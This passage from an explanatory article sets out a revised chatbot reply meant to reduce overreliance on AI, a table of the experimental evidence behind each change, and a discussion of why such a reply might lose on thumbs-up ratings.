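> AI can help with everyday tasks such as planning meals, drafting emails and explaining unfamiliar terms. It also makes mistakes, and its wrong answers can sound as convincing as its right ones, so anything important is worth checking against the original source. If you ask me about a loan, for example, I can point you to the clause to read in your agreement. You may not need AI for some tasks. A paper calendar works well for planning a week, and a friend who knows you may be more help with a family argument. I'm not sure AI would improve your life overall. Is there something in particular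 you'd like to change?

Some of these changes have more experimental support than others.

| Change | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Points to something the user can check | Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, and highlighted routes did so in Vasconcelos and colleagues' hardest mazes |
| Reminds the user to check | Helped with logic questions but not estimates in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* |
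| Expresses doubt in the first person | Reduced agreement with an AI's medical answers and improved accuracy |
| Asks what the user wants to change | No direct test of its effect on reliance |
| Mentions alternatives to AI | No direct test |
| Drops the promise of control | No direct test |

Even for the supported changes, the evidence comes from experiments on factual questions and puzzles, where people could find or work out the right answer. People might also read "I'm not sure AI would improve your life" as modesty and trust the assistant more.

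The new reply might also be less popular. People were less willing to use an AI system that expressed doubt in the first person, and they found advice less helpful when it came with reminders to check it. If a developer compared the two replies by counting thumbs up, the original could easily win. A fairer comparison would also measure overreliance and how well people did without the AI, as in the experiment on the promise of control outlined earlier.

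Mentioning the calendar and the friend could do the most to reduce dependence, but a single sentence may have little effect if talking to the chatbot is always easier than ringing the friend. Later conversations would also need to encourage people to cope for themselves, as one of the companions did in Wang's experiment.
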